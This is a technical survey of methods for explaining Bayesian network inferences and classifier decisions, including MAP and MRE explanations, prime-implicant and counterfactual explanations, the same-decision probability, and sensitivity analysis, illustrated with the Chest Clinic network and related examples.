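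Nielsen and colleagues name lung cancer as the best explanation, but tuberculosis scores equally well by these labels. The label measures how well a cause would produce the evidence if someone imposed it, regardless of how common the cause is. The method also needs a graph whose arrows are known to be causal. For example, a tree built from the equivalent graph in which the arrow runs from bronchitis to smoking could show bronchitis as a cause of the abnormal X-ray.

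### How the methods compare on test networks

Nielsen and colleagues compared their trees with the most probable explanation (MPE), ranking by the generalised Bayes factor, and an older explanation tree by Flores and colleagues. Flores and colleagues choose the variables that give the most information about the other unobserved variables, and rank the tree's branches by probability.

One test concerned a drug that lowers the recovery rate from 70 to 60 per cent in men and from 30 to 20 per cent in women. Both MPE and the older tree explained a patient's recovery by his being a man who took the drug. The generalised Bayes factor was highest for "man", at 2.27, but it was also 1.25 for "took the drug". People who took the drug recovered more often overall because more of them were men. The causal tree gave higher labels to the branches without the drug, so using interventions corrected a mistake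 in this test.

The Chest Clinic results are less convincing. For a breathless smoker, the older tree's best explanation was a normal X-ray, whereas the causal tree gave smoking and bronchitis. For an abnormal X-ray, Nielsen and colleagues criticised the Bayes factor ranking for selecting "either" and missing tuberculosis, but they had excluded "either" from the two tree methods and left it in for the Bayes factor. When Yuan and colleagues used only the three diseases as targets, the Bayes factors were 16.4 for cancer, 9.7 for tuberculosis and 1.25 for bronchitis.

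Removing redundant explanations also addresses a similar complaint about a network of student marks. When Nielsen and colleagues tested the network, the three best explanations of a failed course all included poor theory, and none mentioned poor practical work. After Yuan and colleagues pruned the redundant explanations, "poor theory" ranked first with a score of 3.02, and "poor practical work and no extra activities" ranked second with 2.30.

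Trees do badly when causes work only in combination. In a circuit that Yuan and colleagues tested, current leaks through if gate A is faulty, or if gate B is faulty together with C or D. MRE found all three scenarios, with scores of 42.6 for B and C, 39.4 for A, and 35.9 for B and D. The causal tree started with A and then added C, so its second-best explanation was that C was faulty and A was working, which lets no current through unless B is faulty too. The algorithm adds one variable at a time, so it can overlook B, which looks unimportant on its own.

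These case studies rely on the researchers' own sense of a good explanation. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2012) ran a test with known answers in *Most Relevant Explanation*. They sampled cases from five diagnostic networks, gave each method the abnormal observations, and checked which faults it identified. MRE had higher precision, higher recall or both on four of the networks (Alarm, Circuit, Hepar and SmallHepar). On average, its explanations mentioned 4.3 of the 12 targets in Alarm and 4 of the 9 in Hepar. It did worse on Munin, where every target in the test cases was faulty, so any omission was an error.

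When the test allowed each method three explanations, the researchers kept the one with the best precision, which rewards a varied list and so favoured MRE. The cases also came from the same networks that the methods used, so the probabilities were exactly right, which they never are in a clinic.

### Which explanations people prefer

In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) asked members of the public to judge explanations of events in two networks. One was the leaking circuit, simplified so that the relevant faults always produced a current. The other was a small network in which a genetic risk and a missed vaccination affect a disease. Participants read about the networks in stories about alien diseases or lake ecology. In one experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation of an event. In another, 165 people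 rated explanations from a list.

| Method | Circuit, written | Vaccination, written | Circuit, rated (maximum 7) | Vaccination, rated (maximum 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Most probable explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Older explanation tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |

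The "written" columns give the rank correlation between a method's scores and how often people produced each explanation. The "rated" columns show how much a method's ranking overlapped with people's own. For both kinds of tree, these figures use only the scoring formula. When Pacer and colleagues counted only the explanations that the causal tree would contain, the tree's correlation on the circuit fell from 0.22 to 0.06. People had split almost evenly between A (40 per cent) and B with C (43 per cent), and one tree can't contain both.

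So people don't seem to judge explanations by probability alone, but these results support the two leading methods only modestly. None of the circuit correlations reached the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and the vaccination network had few possible explanations. The causal tree's formula also gave the same top score to 38 different explanations of the circuit's current. A popular explanation also isn't necessarily a good diagnosis. The most common answer was B with C, although it is slightly less probable in advance than A and more complicated.

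### Near-ties

If the doctor asks only about cancer, the MAP is "no cancer", with a probability of 0.511 against 0.489 for cancer. If she asks about cancer and tuberculosis together, the MAP is "cancer, no tuberculosis". Both answers are correct because the 0.511 is divided between patients with neither disease (0.424) and patients with tuberculosis alone (0.087), and neither group is as large as the group with cancer alone. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, warn that choosing the most likely value of each target separately doesn't usually give the MAP, and neither does finding the MPE and dropping the variables of no interest.

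An example that Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work illustrates the second warning. Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. If healthy, he goes hiking with probability 0.9, and if unwell, he usually stays at home. He survives his holiday. If "hiking" is a single value, the most probable combination is that he was healthy and went hiking, at 0.76. If the modeller splits hiking into 100 equally likely trails, each has a probability below 0.01, and the most probable combination becomes "unwell, at home", at 0.15. The probability that he was healthy is 0.84 in both versions. MRE gives "healthy" both times, with a low score of 1.34. However, splitting the trails can also affect MRE. If Mr Smith dies, its result changes from "unwell and hiking" to "unwell", which omits the hiking that made the holiday dangerous.

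Small errors in a table can also change which explanation is most probable when two are nearly tied. If the X-ray's false-positive rate were 0.058 instead of 0.05, the MAP answer for the two diseases would become "neither". MRE would still return "cancer", with a factor of 14.5, but because its answer stays the same, the doctor might not notice how close the probabilities are.

*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) proposes telling the user which missing facts could change the answer. A MAP explanation is "MAP-independent" of an unobserved variable if it would stay the same whatever value that variable had. Conditional independence, the usual test of relevance, is too strict for this purpose. In the X-ray case, a visit to Asia is relevant by that test because it makes cancer less likely, but "cancer, no tuberculosis" remains the most probable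 pair whether or not the patient has visited Asia.

Knowing whether the patient smokes, however, can change the answer. If she doesn't, which has a 31 per cent chance given the X-ray, the answer becomes "neither disease", with a probability of 0.71. Learning that she doesn't have bronchitis, or isn't breathless, would also change the answer. A doctor could use this to decide what to ask next. Testing variables one at a time isn't always enough, though. Kwisthout gives a network in which two variables can change the answer only together.

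### Rare causes

The generalised Bayes factor gives some weight to how common a cause is. Cancer and tuberculosis make an abnormal X-ray equally likely, but cancer scores higher because it is more common. The effect is weak, since cancer's score is only 1.7 times as high although it is more than five times as common as tuberculosis.

Suppose one person in a million had a disease that always caused breathlessness. The probability of breathlessness in the Chest Clinic is 0.436, so the disease would score about 1/0.436 = 2.3 as an explanation, higher than lung cancer at 1.97. Yet a breathless patient would have about a two in a million chance of having the rare disease, compared with one in ten for lung cancer. Bronchitis would still rank first, at 6.14, but the second-ranked explanation would be useless for diagnosis. A program that reports these scores should also print the probability of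 each explanation.

### Computational cost

All of these answers are easy to compute in the Chest Clinic, but Park and Darwiche show that in larger networks MAP is much harder than MPE. Even for MPE, deciding whether any combination has a probability above some threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But checking a proposed combination takes only a few multiplications. With MAP, even the check requires a sum over all the variables outside the target set, which can itself be intractable. The MAP problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines the difficulty of the search with that of the sum.

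MAP remains NP-complete on polytrees (networks with at most one path between any two nodes), where MPE and ordinary probabilities are easy to compute. In general, even finding an answer within a fixed factor of the best is NP-hard. Exact algorithms must sum out the other variables before maximising over the targets, and this order can create huge intermediate tables. Park and Darwiche use local search instead, which often finds accurate answers but can't guarantee them.

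MRE has to compare even more candidates. Twelve yes/no targets have 4,096 complete assignments, and 531,440 assignments when partial ones are included. Yuan and colleagues searched all of them in their experiments, and acknowledged that large real networks would need a faster method.

One shortcut for MAP is to identify the variables that rarely affect the answer. *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables* (2024) describes a heuristic that samples values for those variables and sums only over the relevant ones. A variable's relevance here is the share of value combinations for the other non-target variables in which changing that variable's value would change the best explanation.

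## Explaining a classification or a decision

A doctor who uses the Chest Clinic network has to turn a probability into an action, such as ordering a biopsy or sending the patient home. The usual way to do this is to set a threshold. Suppose the clinic orders a biopsy whenever the probability of lung cancer is at least 0.5. A patient with an abnormal X-ray has a probability of 0.49 and won't get a biopsy, but a smoker with the same X-ray has a probability of 0.65 and will. A clinic that worried more about missed cancers than about needless biopsies would choose a lower threshold.

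A network used like this is a classifier. It has a class variable C, such as lung cancer, and some features whose values x the doctor observes. With a threshold T, its decision function is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(C=\text{yes}\mid x)\ge T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This function outputs only yes or no. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) proposed converting the network into a diagram of the function and using logic to explain the decisions.

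### From probabilities to a diagram

A naive Bayes classifier might diagnose a disease from three symptoms. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because each symptom then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The prior log-odds are −0.5, a probability of 0.38. Symptom 1 adds 2 if it is present and subtracts 2 if it is absent. In the same way, symptom 2 adds or subtracts 1.5, and symptom 3 adds or subtracts 0.5. The classifier diagnoses the disease if the total log-odds are at least 0, a probability of at least 0.5.

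| Symptom 1 | Symptom 2 | Symptom 3 | Log-odds | Probability | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 3.5 | 0.97 | yes |
| present | present | absent | 2.5 | 0.92 | yes |
| present | absent | present | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| present | absent | absent | −0.5 | 0.38 | no |
| absent | present | present | −0.5 | 0.38 | no |
| absent | present | absent | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
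| absent | absent | present | −3.5 | 0.03 | no |
| absent | absent | absent | −4.5 | 0.01 | no |

An ordered decision diagram replaces the eight rows with three questions, one for each symptom, in a fixed order. The questions stop once the answer is certain. If symptom 1 is absent, the total is −2.5 and the other two can add at most 2, so the answer is "no". If it is present, the total is 1.5 and the next question is about symptom 2. If that is present too, the total is 3 and the answer is "yes". Otherwise the total is 0 and the answer depends on symptom 3.

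The compiler builds larger diagrams by adding one feature at a time. After each step, it merges any two branches that would lead to the same decisions for all values of the remaining features. For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes/no features, this limits the diagram to roughly 2^(n/2) nodes, whereas the table has 2^n rows. Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which are tree-shaped networks with the class at the root and the features at the leaves. The limit for these is roughly 2^(3n/4) nodes.

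### Two ways to say which features mattered

A minimum-cardinality explanation, or MC-explanation, identifies which positive features were responsible for a positive decision. For a case x with f(x) = 1, it is a case x* with f(x*) = 1 in which every positive feature is also positive in x, and no other such case has fewer positive features. For a negative decision, the definition swaps positive and negative throughout.

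A prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation, is a set of observed values that is enough to determine the decision. It is a part z of the case x such that every full case containing z gets the same decision as x, and no smaller part of z has this property. Later authors often call it a sufficient reason.

The patient with all three symptoms has two PI-explanations, symptoms 1 and 2 together and symptoms 1 and 3 together. Symptoms 2 and 3 aren't enough, because the total is −0.5 if symptom 1 is absent. Symptom 1 alone isn't enough either. The MC-explanations pick out the same two pairs.

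The two definitions can give different explanations even for a small classifier. Shih and colleagues describe a university that admits students based on work experience, the entrance exam, grades and whether they are applying for the first time. An applicant who is positive on all four has one MC-explanation, which consists of work experience and good grades. She has three PI-explanations: those two features, everything except grades, and everything except work experience. The MC-explanation omits the two longer sets, so she can't learn from it that she would have been admitted with poor grades.

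This classifier is monotone, meaning that making a feature positive never turns a yes into a no. Shih and colleagues proved that for monotone classifiers the MC-explanations match the shortest PI-explanations. Without monotonicity, the two can differ greatly. In their study of 16 key votes in the US House of Representatives, a naive Bayes classifier predicted a member's party from the votes with 91.0 per cent accuracy, and they compiled it into a diagram of 630 nodes. One Republican, who had voted yes seven times, had five MC-explanations with three yes-votes each, one of which consisted of his votes on a physician fee freeze, aid to El Salvador and crime. His two shortest PI-explanations needed nine votes each, including five no-votes in one and four in the other.

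The MC-explanation shows only that a member with those three yes-votes and 13 no-votes would also be classified as a Republican. It leaves the no-votes implicit, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the three yes-votes alone determined the classification.

Once the diagram exists, the explanations are quick to compute. The time for MC-explanations grows in proportion to the diagram's size. PI-explanations have no such guarantee, but on four datasets with 15 to 22 features, Shih and colleagues' algorithm took about 0.02 seconds per case. The diagrams it produced for the explanations of a single case averaged 111 to 446 nodes, compared with 432 to 5,086 for all the prime implicants of the decision function.

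### Why this diagnosis and not another

A set of symptoms sufficient for a diagnosis may not answer the patient's question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology and found that most authors treat "why" questions as contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't name the alternative.

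*Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks* (Koopman and Renooij, 2021) combines two explanations for a user who expected the target to have the value t′ when its most probable value is t. A sufficient explanation is a smallest part of the evidence that makes t the most probable value, whatever values the other evidence variables take. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of changes to the evidence values that would make t′ the most probable value if the rest of the evidence stayed the same.

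For the patient with three symptoms, there are two counterfactual explanations for "no disease". Either symptom 1 is absent, or symptoms 2 and 3 are both absent. Koopman and Renooij prove that a counterfactual explanation must change at least one variable in every sufficient set, because an unchanged set would still force the original answer. Symptom 1 is in both of this patient's sufficient sets, so changing it alone is enough.

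Their own example uses Child, a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies. The evidence is a report of an enlarged left ventricle, two blood gas readings and an X-ray showing too little blood in the lungs. The network diagnoses a blocked pulmonary valve (PAIVS), but the user expected transposed arteries (TGA). The ventricle report and the X-ray are enough on their own to produce the PAIVS diagnosis. Four changes to the evidence (counterfactuals) would produce TGA instead. The simplest is an X-ray that shows too much blood in the lungs. The other three all include a normal ventricle report and a different X-ray result, and one also includes lower oxygen.

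The algorithm starts with all the evidence fixed and frees one variable at a time. If the answer can change when some variables are free, it can also change when more are freed, so the algorithm doesn't look for sufficient sets among smaller subsets of the remaining evidence. For Child, it found the sufficient explanation after 11 calculations and all the counterfactuals after 39, out of 60 possible combinations of evidence.

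When there are several possible diagnoses, changing the diagnosis to a particular one can require more changes to a patient's results than changing it to any other. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* gives an example with three types of disease. A patient has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the classifier diagnoses type 2. If her blood pressure were normal, the diagnosis would be type 1. A diagnosis of type 0 would require two changes, for example normal blood pressure and a negative scan.

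Recent work distinguishes more carefully between the questions an explanation can answer. *Why this and not that?* (2025) formalises "Why P, but not Q?" in logic and distinguishes it from the counterfactual question of what would have led to Q. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes present features whose absence would change a decision from absent features whose presence would change it. It finds that the two satisfy different axioms and so convey different information. It calls the absent features "sufficient reasons", but in the work on Bayesian networks a sufficient reason is a set of present values that keeps the decision the same.

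### Whether more evidence would change the decision

Doctors often have to decide before all the results are in. The same-decision probability, or SDP, is the probability that the decision would stay the same if they waited for certain unknown facts H. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define it for a decision d that the evidence e has already pushed past the threshold:

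$$\text{SDP}=\sum_h\,[P(d\mid e,h)\ge T]\;P(h\mid e)$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the doctor knows only that symptom 1 is present. The log-odds are 1.5, so the probability of disease is 0.82 and the classifier predicts disease. The decision would change only if symptoms 2 and 3 were both absent, which has probability 0.15, so the same-decision probability (SDP) is 0.85. If she knows instead that symptoms 2 and 3 are present, the log-odds and the probability of disease are the same. But now the absence of symptom 1 would reverse the decision, and the SDP is only 0.74.

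Chen and colleagues found larger differences in a network that detects computer intrusions from four sensors. With a threshold of 0.5, one version of the network gave a 0.775 probability of an intrusion after two readings, but an SDP of only 0.781. Another version gave a probability of 0.599 with an SDP of 1, so no reading from the other two sensors could have changed the decision. The distance from the threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether to take more readings. But an SDP of 1 doesn't mean the decision is right, since the second version still gave about a 40 per cent chance that there was no intrusion.

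The unknown facts can include whether the evidence is reliable. In another example from Chen and colleagues, two sensors report positive results, and each may be truthful, stuck or lying. The probability of the hypothesis is 0.88, above the decision threshold of 0.6. If the sensors' states were known, the decision would stay the same in four of the nine possible combinations, which together have a probability of 0.975.

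The SDP depends heavily on which facts count as unknown. Derks and de Waal use the Chest Clinic network to decide whether a patient smokes, given that "either" is yes. The probability of smoking is 0.84 and their threshold is 0.55. They report an SDP of 83.88 per cent for a scenario in which the patient may be hiding a trip to Asia. By the definition above, however, the SDP is 1 if the trip is the only unknown fact, because the probability of smoking is above the threshold both with a trip (0.71) and without one (0.85). If the unknown fact is tuberculosis, the SDP is 0.84, close to their figure. Learning that the patient has tuberculosis would lower the probability of smoking to 0.50, below the threshold, because tuberculosis would explain why "either" is yes.

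The same-decision probability (SDP) also depends on the threshold. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, studied how the SDP responds to changes in the threshold and applied the results to explaining classifiers. When the doctor knows only symptom 1, the SDP is 0.85 for any threshold from 0.38 to 0.62. At a threshold of 0.65, it drops to 0.70, because the absence of symptom 2 would then reverse the decision even if symptom 3 were present.

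### Whether different tables would change the decision

The SDP takes the probability tables as given. Sensitivity analysis measures how far a table entry can change before the decision changes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) builds on an earlier result that any posterior is a ratio of two linear functions of a table entry. A program can therefore work out the posterior's whole curve from a few calculations and find where it crosses the decision threshold.

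In the Chest Clinic network, let r be the probability of an abnormal X-ray in a patient with neither disease, which the table gives as 0.05. Then

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{abnormal X-ray})=\frac{0.0539}{0.0635+0.9352\,r}$$

The probability of cancer after an abnormal X-ray reaches 0.5 when r, the share of patients with neither disease whose X-rays are abnormal, falls to 0.047. In a database of 10,000 patients, about 9,350 have neither disease, and changing about 25 of their X-rays from abnormal to normal would lower r that far. The clinic would then order biopsies for patients with an abnormal X-ray and no other information. Ordinary sampling error could easily lower r as much, and so could a tamperer. The decision for a known smoker is much harder to change, since r would have to rise to almost 0.10 before the probability of cancer dropped below 0.5. Some entries can't change the decision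 for patients with only an abnormal X-ray. Whatever share of patients had visited Asia, their probability of cancer would be between 0.37 and 0.49, which is still below 0.5.

An explanation can be less stable than the decision it explains. For the patient with all three symptoms, the diagnosis would reverse only if the prior probability of disease fell from 0.38 to below 0.02. But if it fell to 0.26, symptoms 1 and 3 would no longer be sufficient for the diagnosis, leaving symptoms 1 and 2 as the only explanation.

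Testing entries one at a time can miss the combined effect of several small errors, but checking for that effect is hard. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) proves that deciding whether a given set of changes moves a probability by less than some bound is at least as hard as estimating the probability itself. For some simple structures, such as trees, the paper's approximate method can still give tight bounds.

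### Faithful to the model, not to the patient

A correctly compiled diagram gives the same decision as the network for every combination of features, so a PI-explanation is a proven statement about the classifier. Methods that treat the classifier as a black box and sample its answers handle larger models but lack this guarantee. The SDP and sensitivity analysis are also exact, unless the program approximates them.

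None of these methods tests whether the network matches reality. The voting classifier misclassifies one member in eleven, and the explanations for those members are as rigorous as the rest. If someone had altered its tables, the explanations would be just as faithful to the altered classifier. The SDP is more exposed to errors and tampering than a PI-explanation, because it depends on the network's probabilities for the missing facts as well as on its decisions.

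Counterfactual explanations also describe only the classifier. If the smoker with the abnormal X-ray had been a non-smoker, her probability of cancer would have been 0.14 and the clinic wouldn't have ordered a biopsy. This is true of the network's decision, but she can't infer from it whether giving up smoking now would help. Similarly, replacing her X-ray with a normal one would cancel the biopsy but wouldn't remove any cancer.

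### Is it practical?

One objection is that exact explanations take too much computation. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks and their Computational Complexity*, a Utrecht thesis, shows that finding contrastive explanations for Bayesian network classifiers is NP-hard and finding sufficient ones is co-NP-hard. Computing the same-decision probability (SDP) is harder still in general networks, where it is PP^PP-complete, although Chen and colleagues' exact algorithm handled some artificial networks with up to 100 variables.

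Compilation can be defended because most of the computation is done only once. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that counterfactuals are hard to compute for most models, but lists decision diagrams among the exceptions. Compilers have also become much faster. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* reports a test on 554 problems from five networks, with a four-hour limit per problem. The previous compiler finished 166 and the new one 492. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the resulting circuit had 2,453 nodes for about 4.2 million possible cases.

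That is a convincing reply for classifiers of this size, but the test problems had at most 30 features, and the new compiler still could not compile 62 of them. A clinic would also have to recompile whenever it updated the tables or moved the threshold. Searching the network directly avoids compilation, but 30 evidence variables have about a billion subsets. Koopman and Renooij's method can skip many of these subsets when higher values of the evidence always make higher values of the target more likely.

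The other objection is that a decision can have too many explanations. The Republican with seven yes-votes has 30 PI-explanations, and the method gives no reason to prefer any one. Koopman and Renooij suggest choosing by length or by the network's probabilities, which the compiled diagram no longer contains. Koopman's master's thesis, *Computing contrastive, counterfactual explanations for Bayesian networks*, offers two selection methods and templates for putting the results into words. Another option is to accept explanations that don't fully guarantee the decision. Symptom 1 alone isn't sufficient, but with an SDP of 0.85 it may be more useful to a doctor than two separate pairs.

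Choosing one explanation also gives power to whoever chooses. In Shih and colleagues' admissions example, an applicant who is negative on all four features has five PI-explanations for her rejection. The university could truthfully say that her failed exam and poor grades were enough, or that her lack of work experience and her earlier application were. She might find the second explanation much easier to contest. Picking the shortest doesn't help, because each of the five mentions two features. The university could instead summarise all five by telling her that any two of her four shortcomings were enough, except the failed exam together with the earlier application. The congressman's 30 explanations, with at least nine votes in each, would be much harder to summarise.

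## Explaining the reasoning, and what users understood

A smoker with an abnormal X-ray has a 0.65 probability of lung cancer in the Chest Clinic network, up from 0.055 before the doctor knew either fact. The doctor may want to know how much each fact contributed, and through which other variables. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, find that most methods for answering this have the same four parts. These methods measure the impact of each finding (an observed fact) on the target variable and select the findings with the most impact. They also separate the findings that support the conclusion from those that conflict with it, and trace the chain of variables between the findings and the target.

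### Measuring the impact of a finding

There are two simple ways to measure a finding's impact. BANTER, a medical tutoring program, adds the finding to an empty case and compares the resulting probability with the prior. INSITE, which Suermondt described in 1992, removes the finding from the full case and measures how much the probability changes.

Adding a finding to an empty case can give a very different answer from removing it from the full case. Adding smoking to an empty case raises the probability of lung cancer by 0.045, whereas removing it from the smoker's full case lowers the probability by 0.157. For the X-ray, the figures are 0.434 and 0.546. The additions sum to 0.479 and the removals to 0.703, but the two findings together raise the probability by 0.591.

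Part of the trouble is that probabilities can't rise above 1. Some methods instead use the weight of evidence, the natural logarithm of the generalised Bayes factor, which measures how much a finding changes the log-odds of cancer. Smoking has a weight of 0.65 and the abnormal X-ray has a weight of 2.80. Adding both to the prior log-odds of −2.84 gives log-odds of about 0.6, or a probability of 0.65. The sum is exact because smoking and the X-ray are independent once we know whether the patient has lung cancer.

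Changing the scale doesn't help when findings interact:

| Evidence | Probability of lung cancer | Change from 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray | 0.489 | +0.434 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.055 | 0 |
| Abnormal X-ray and tuberculosis | 0.055 | 0 |
| No tuberculosis | 0.055 | 0 |
| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis | 0.533 | +0.478 |

Neither the presence nor the absence of tuberculosis has any impact by itself. But its presence cancels the whole effect of the X-ray by explaining the result away, and its absence makes that effect stronger.

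Both measures can fail on the same case. Suppose a patient has tuberculosis and lung cancer, and the target is "either". Adding one of the diseases to an empty case raises the probability of "either" from 0.065 to 1, so the two impacts sum to 1.87, twice the actual change. Removing one of them from the full case has no impact, because the other disease keeps the probability at 1. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that removing findings one at a time can miss influential evidence in this way. They accept the risk because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of findings.

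Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, describe the interaction instead of reducing it to one number. Their explanation gives what a finding contributes without the interacting findings, then how those findings change the situation, and then what it contributes with them included. A doctor would learn that the abnormal X-ray alone would greatly raise the probability of cancer, but that it makes no difference to that probability if the patient is known to have tuberculosis.

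### The incremental method

Kyrimi and colleagues designed their method for clinicians under time pressure. It needs no input from the user and also works with continuous variables, such as blood pressure. It has three levels of detail, which the program produces as follows.

1. Remove each finding in turn and measure how far the target's distribution moves.
2. Set a threshold. Take the point halfway from the full-evidence probability back to the prior, and use its distance from the full-evidence probability. If fewer than half of the findings reach this threshold, lower it until at least half do.
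3. Check whether each selected finding moves the target in the same direction as all the evidence together. The selected findings, sorted into supporting and conflicting, make up level 1.
4. Take the target's parents, its children and its children's other parents, a set called the Markov blanket. Keep the unobserved ones that lie on an active path from the selected findings. Level 2 shows how the evidence has changed their probabilities.
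5. Repeat the test for support and conflict on each of these intermediate variables. This is level 3.

The method measures distance with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

A change in probability from 0.90 to 0.91 matters more than one from 0.50 to 0.51, because it is closer to certainty. INSITE used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is undefined when it requires division by zero.

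In one worked example, six findings together raise a probability from 0.097 to 0.2. The halfway point is 0.1485 and the threshold is 0.048, which three of the findings reach. The strongest supports the increase, because the probability would be only 0.11 without it. The other two conflict with the increase, because removing one would raise the probability to 0.27 and removing the other would raise it to 0.26. A fourth finding, whose removal would lower the probability to 0.15, just misses the threshold. The user therefore sees one finding in favour and two against, although the probability has about doubled.

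The selection rule can also omit a finding that changes a decision. For the smoker with the abnormal X-ray, the impacts are 0.43 for the X-ray and 0.11 for smoking, and the impact threshold is 0.21. The X-ray is already half of the evidence, so the program stops there and leaves out smoking. But her smoking takes her past the 0.5 threshold for a biopsy.

Kyrimi and colleagues' clinical example is a network that predicts coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood clots poorly, during an injured patient's first ten minutes in hospital. For one patient, the program reports a probability of 11 per cent, described as a 14 per cent increase over the average trauma patient's. The increase is relative, so the actual rise is little more than one percentage point.

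Level 1 lists four supporting findings: at least 500 ml of fluids before reaching hospital, a very low consciousness score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. Three findings conflict: a systolic blood pressure of 168, no long bone fracture and a lactate level of 0.9. The program marks the first three supporting findings as "very important", meaning that removing any one of them would change the probability more than removing all the evidence would. This is possible because the supporting and conflicting findings nearly cancel each other out. A finding can therefore gain or lose the label when other findings change.

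At level 2, the program reduces the 11 variables in the Markov blanket to two. These are severe tissue injury, with a probability of 49 per cent (more than three times the average), and a normal supply of oxygen to the tissues, with a probability of 95 per cent. Level 3 links the findings to these variables. For example, the blood pressure and lactate readings support a normal oxygen supply, while the blood in the chest conflicts with it. A doctor can see from this that the patient is badly injured but still has good circulation.

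In a large network, a finding may be many steps from the target, and the Markov blanket includes only the variables at the end of that path. INSITE traced whole chains and discarded any that contained a variable the evidence hardly changed. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest adding another level of explanation when the shorter one leaves out too much.

### Support graphs and factor arguments

Lawyers and judges are used to weighing arguments, so researchers in legal reasoning have tried to turn networks into arguments. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-phase method by Timmer and colleagues. The program first builds a support graph, with the target at the root and the possible chains of reasoning leading to it. Once it has the observations for a case, it builds arguments from the graph and presents them as a tree. For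 the smoker with the abnormal X-ray, one branch would lead directly from smoking to lung cancer, and the other would lead there from the X-ray through the "either" node.

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) object that support graphs don't separate the effects of the premises, so a user can't tell which finding or route made the most difference. Their alternative develops Sevilla's proposal, in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021), to split the reasoning into independent arguments and rank them.

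A factor argument is a set of routes along which evidence reaches the target. The program estimates its effect by working along each route one table at a time. For a yes/no target, the effect is a number that multiplies the odds of "yes", and the argument's strength is the logarithm of that number. Two arguments are independent if

$$\text{effect}(A_1)\times\text{effect}(A_2)=\text{effect}(A_1\text{ and }A_2\text{ together})$$

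The program presents approximately independent arguments separately and combines the others into one. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with a variable C that is true only if A and B are both true. Observing either A or B alone multiplies the odds of C by 3. If the two effects were independent, observing both would multiply the odds by 9, but it actually makes C certain, so the user has to see A and B in one argument.

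Suppose a Chest Clinic patient has an abnormal X-ray and is known not to have tuberculosis. The X-ray multiplies the odds of "either" by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6. Without tuberculosis, "either" can be true only because of cancer, so the odds of cancer rise by the same factor. This gives a cancer probability of 0.53, which is exactly right.

The estimate is much worse if the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has tuberculosis. Each step uses only one table and ignores how common a parent outside the argument is, so tuberculosis is treated as if half of all patients had it. The X-ray result then appears to multiply the odds of cancer by 1.9, when the true figure is 16.4. This gives an estimated probability of cancer of 0.10 instead of 0.49.

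Sevilla and colleagues call their formula for each step "purely heuristic". They tested it on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random cases for each, and compared its probabilities with those from a standard message-passing algorithm. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, but the rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the method is better at ranking probabilities than at calculating them. It also becomes much slower as networks grow, and they recommend it for networks of around 20 variables.

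### Putting the reasoning into words

The program uses templates to turn a factor argument into text. It converts each change in log-odds into a word: "certainly" for a change above 10, "strongly" above 1, "moderately" above 0.5, "weakly" above 0.1 and "tenuously" below that. With natural logarithms, "strongly" covers any change that multiplies the odds by between 2.7 and about 22,000. So the program would call a disease "strongly more likely" if its probability rose from one in a million to ten in a million.

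A second template, for explaining away, compares the conclusion with what it would have been without evidence about the competing cause. For the patient without tuberculosis, the text first states that patients for whom "either" is true usually have lung cancer, then that the absence of tuberculosis makes this more certain. This is correct, since the exact probability of lung cancer rises from 0.85 to 1.

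Language models could make such text less stilted. Nyberg and colleagues consider them a natural next step, but warn that a model could misrepresent the inference unless someone trains it well and validates its responses. They wrote their own explanations by hand from templates, and report that the earlier methods they reviewed all used templates too. None of these studies measured whether a language model's wording accurately reflected a network's probabilities. A proper test would need to check that every sentence names the right variable and gives the right direction and roughly the right size of change.

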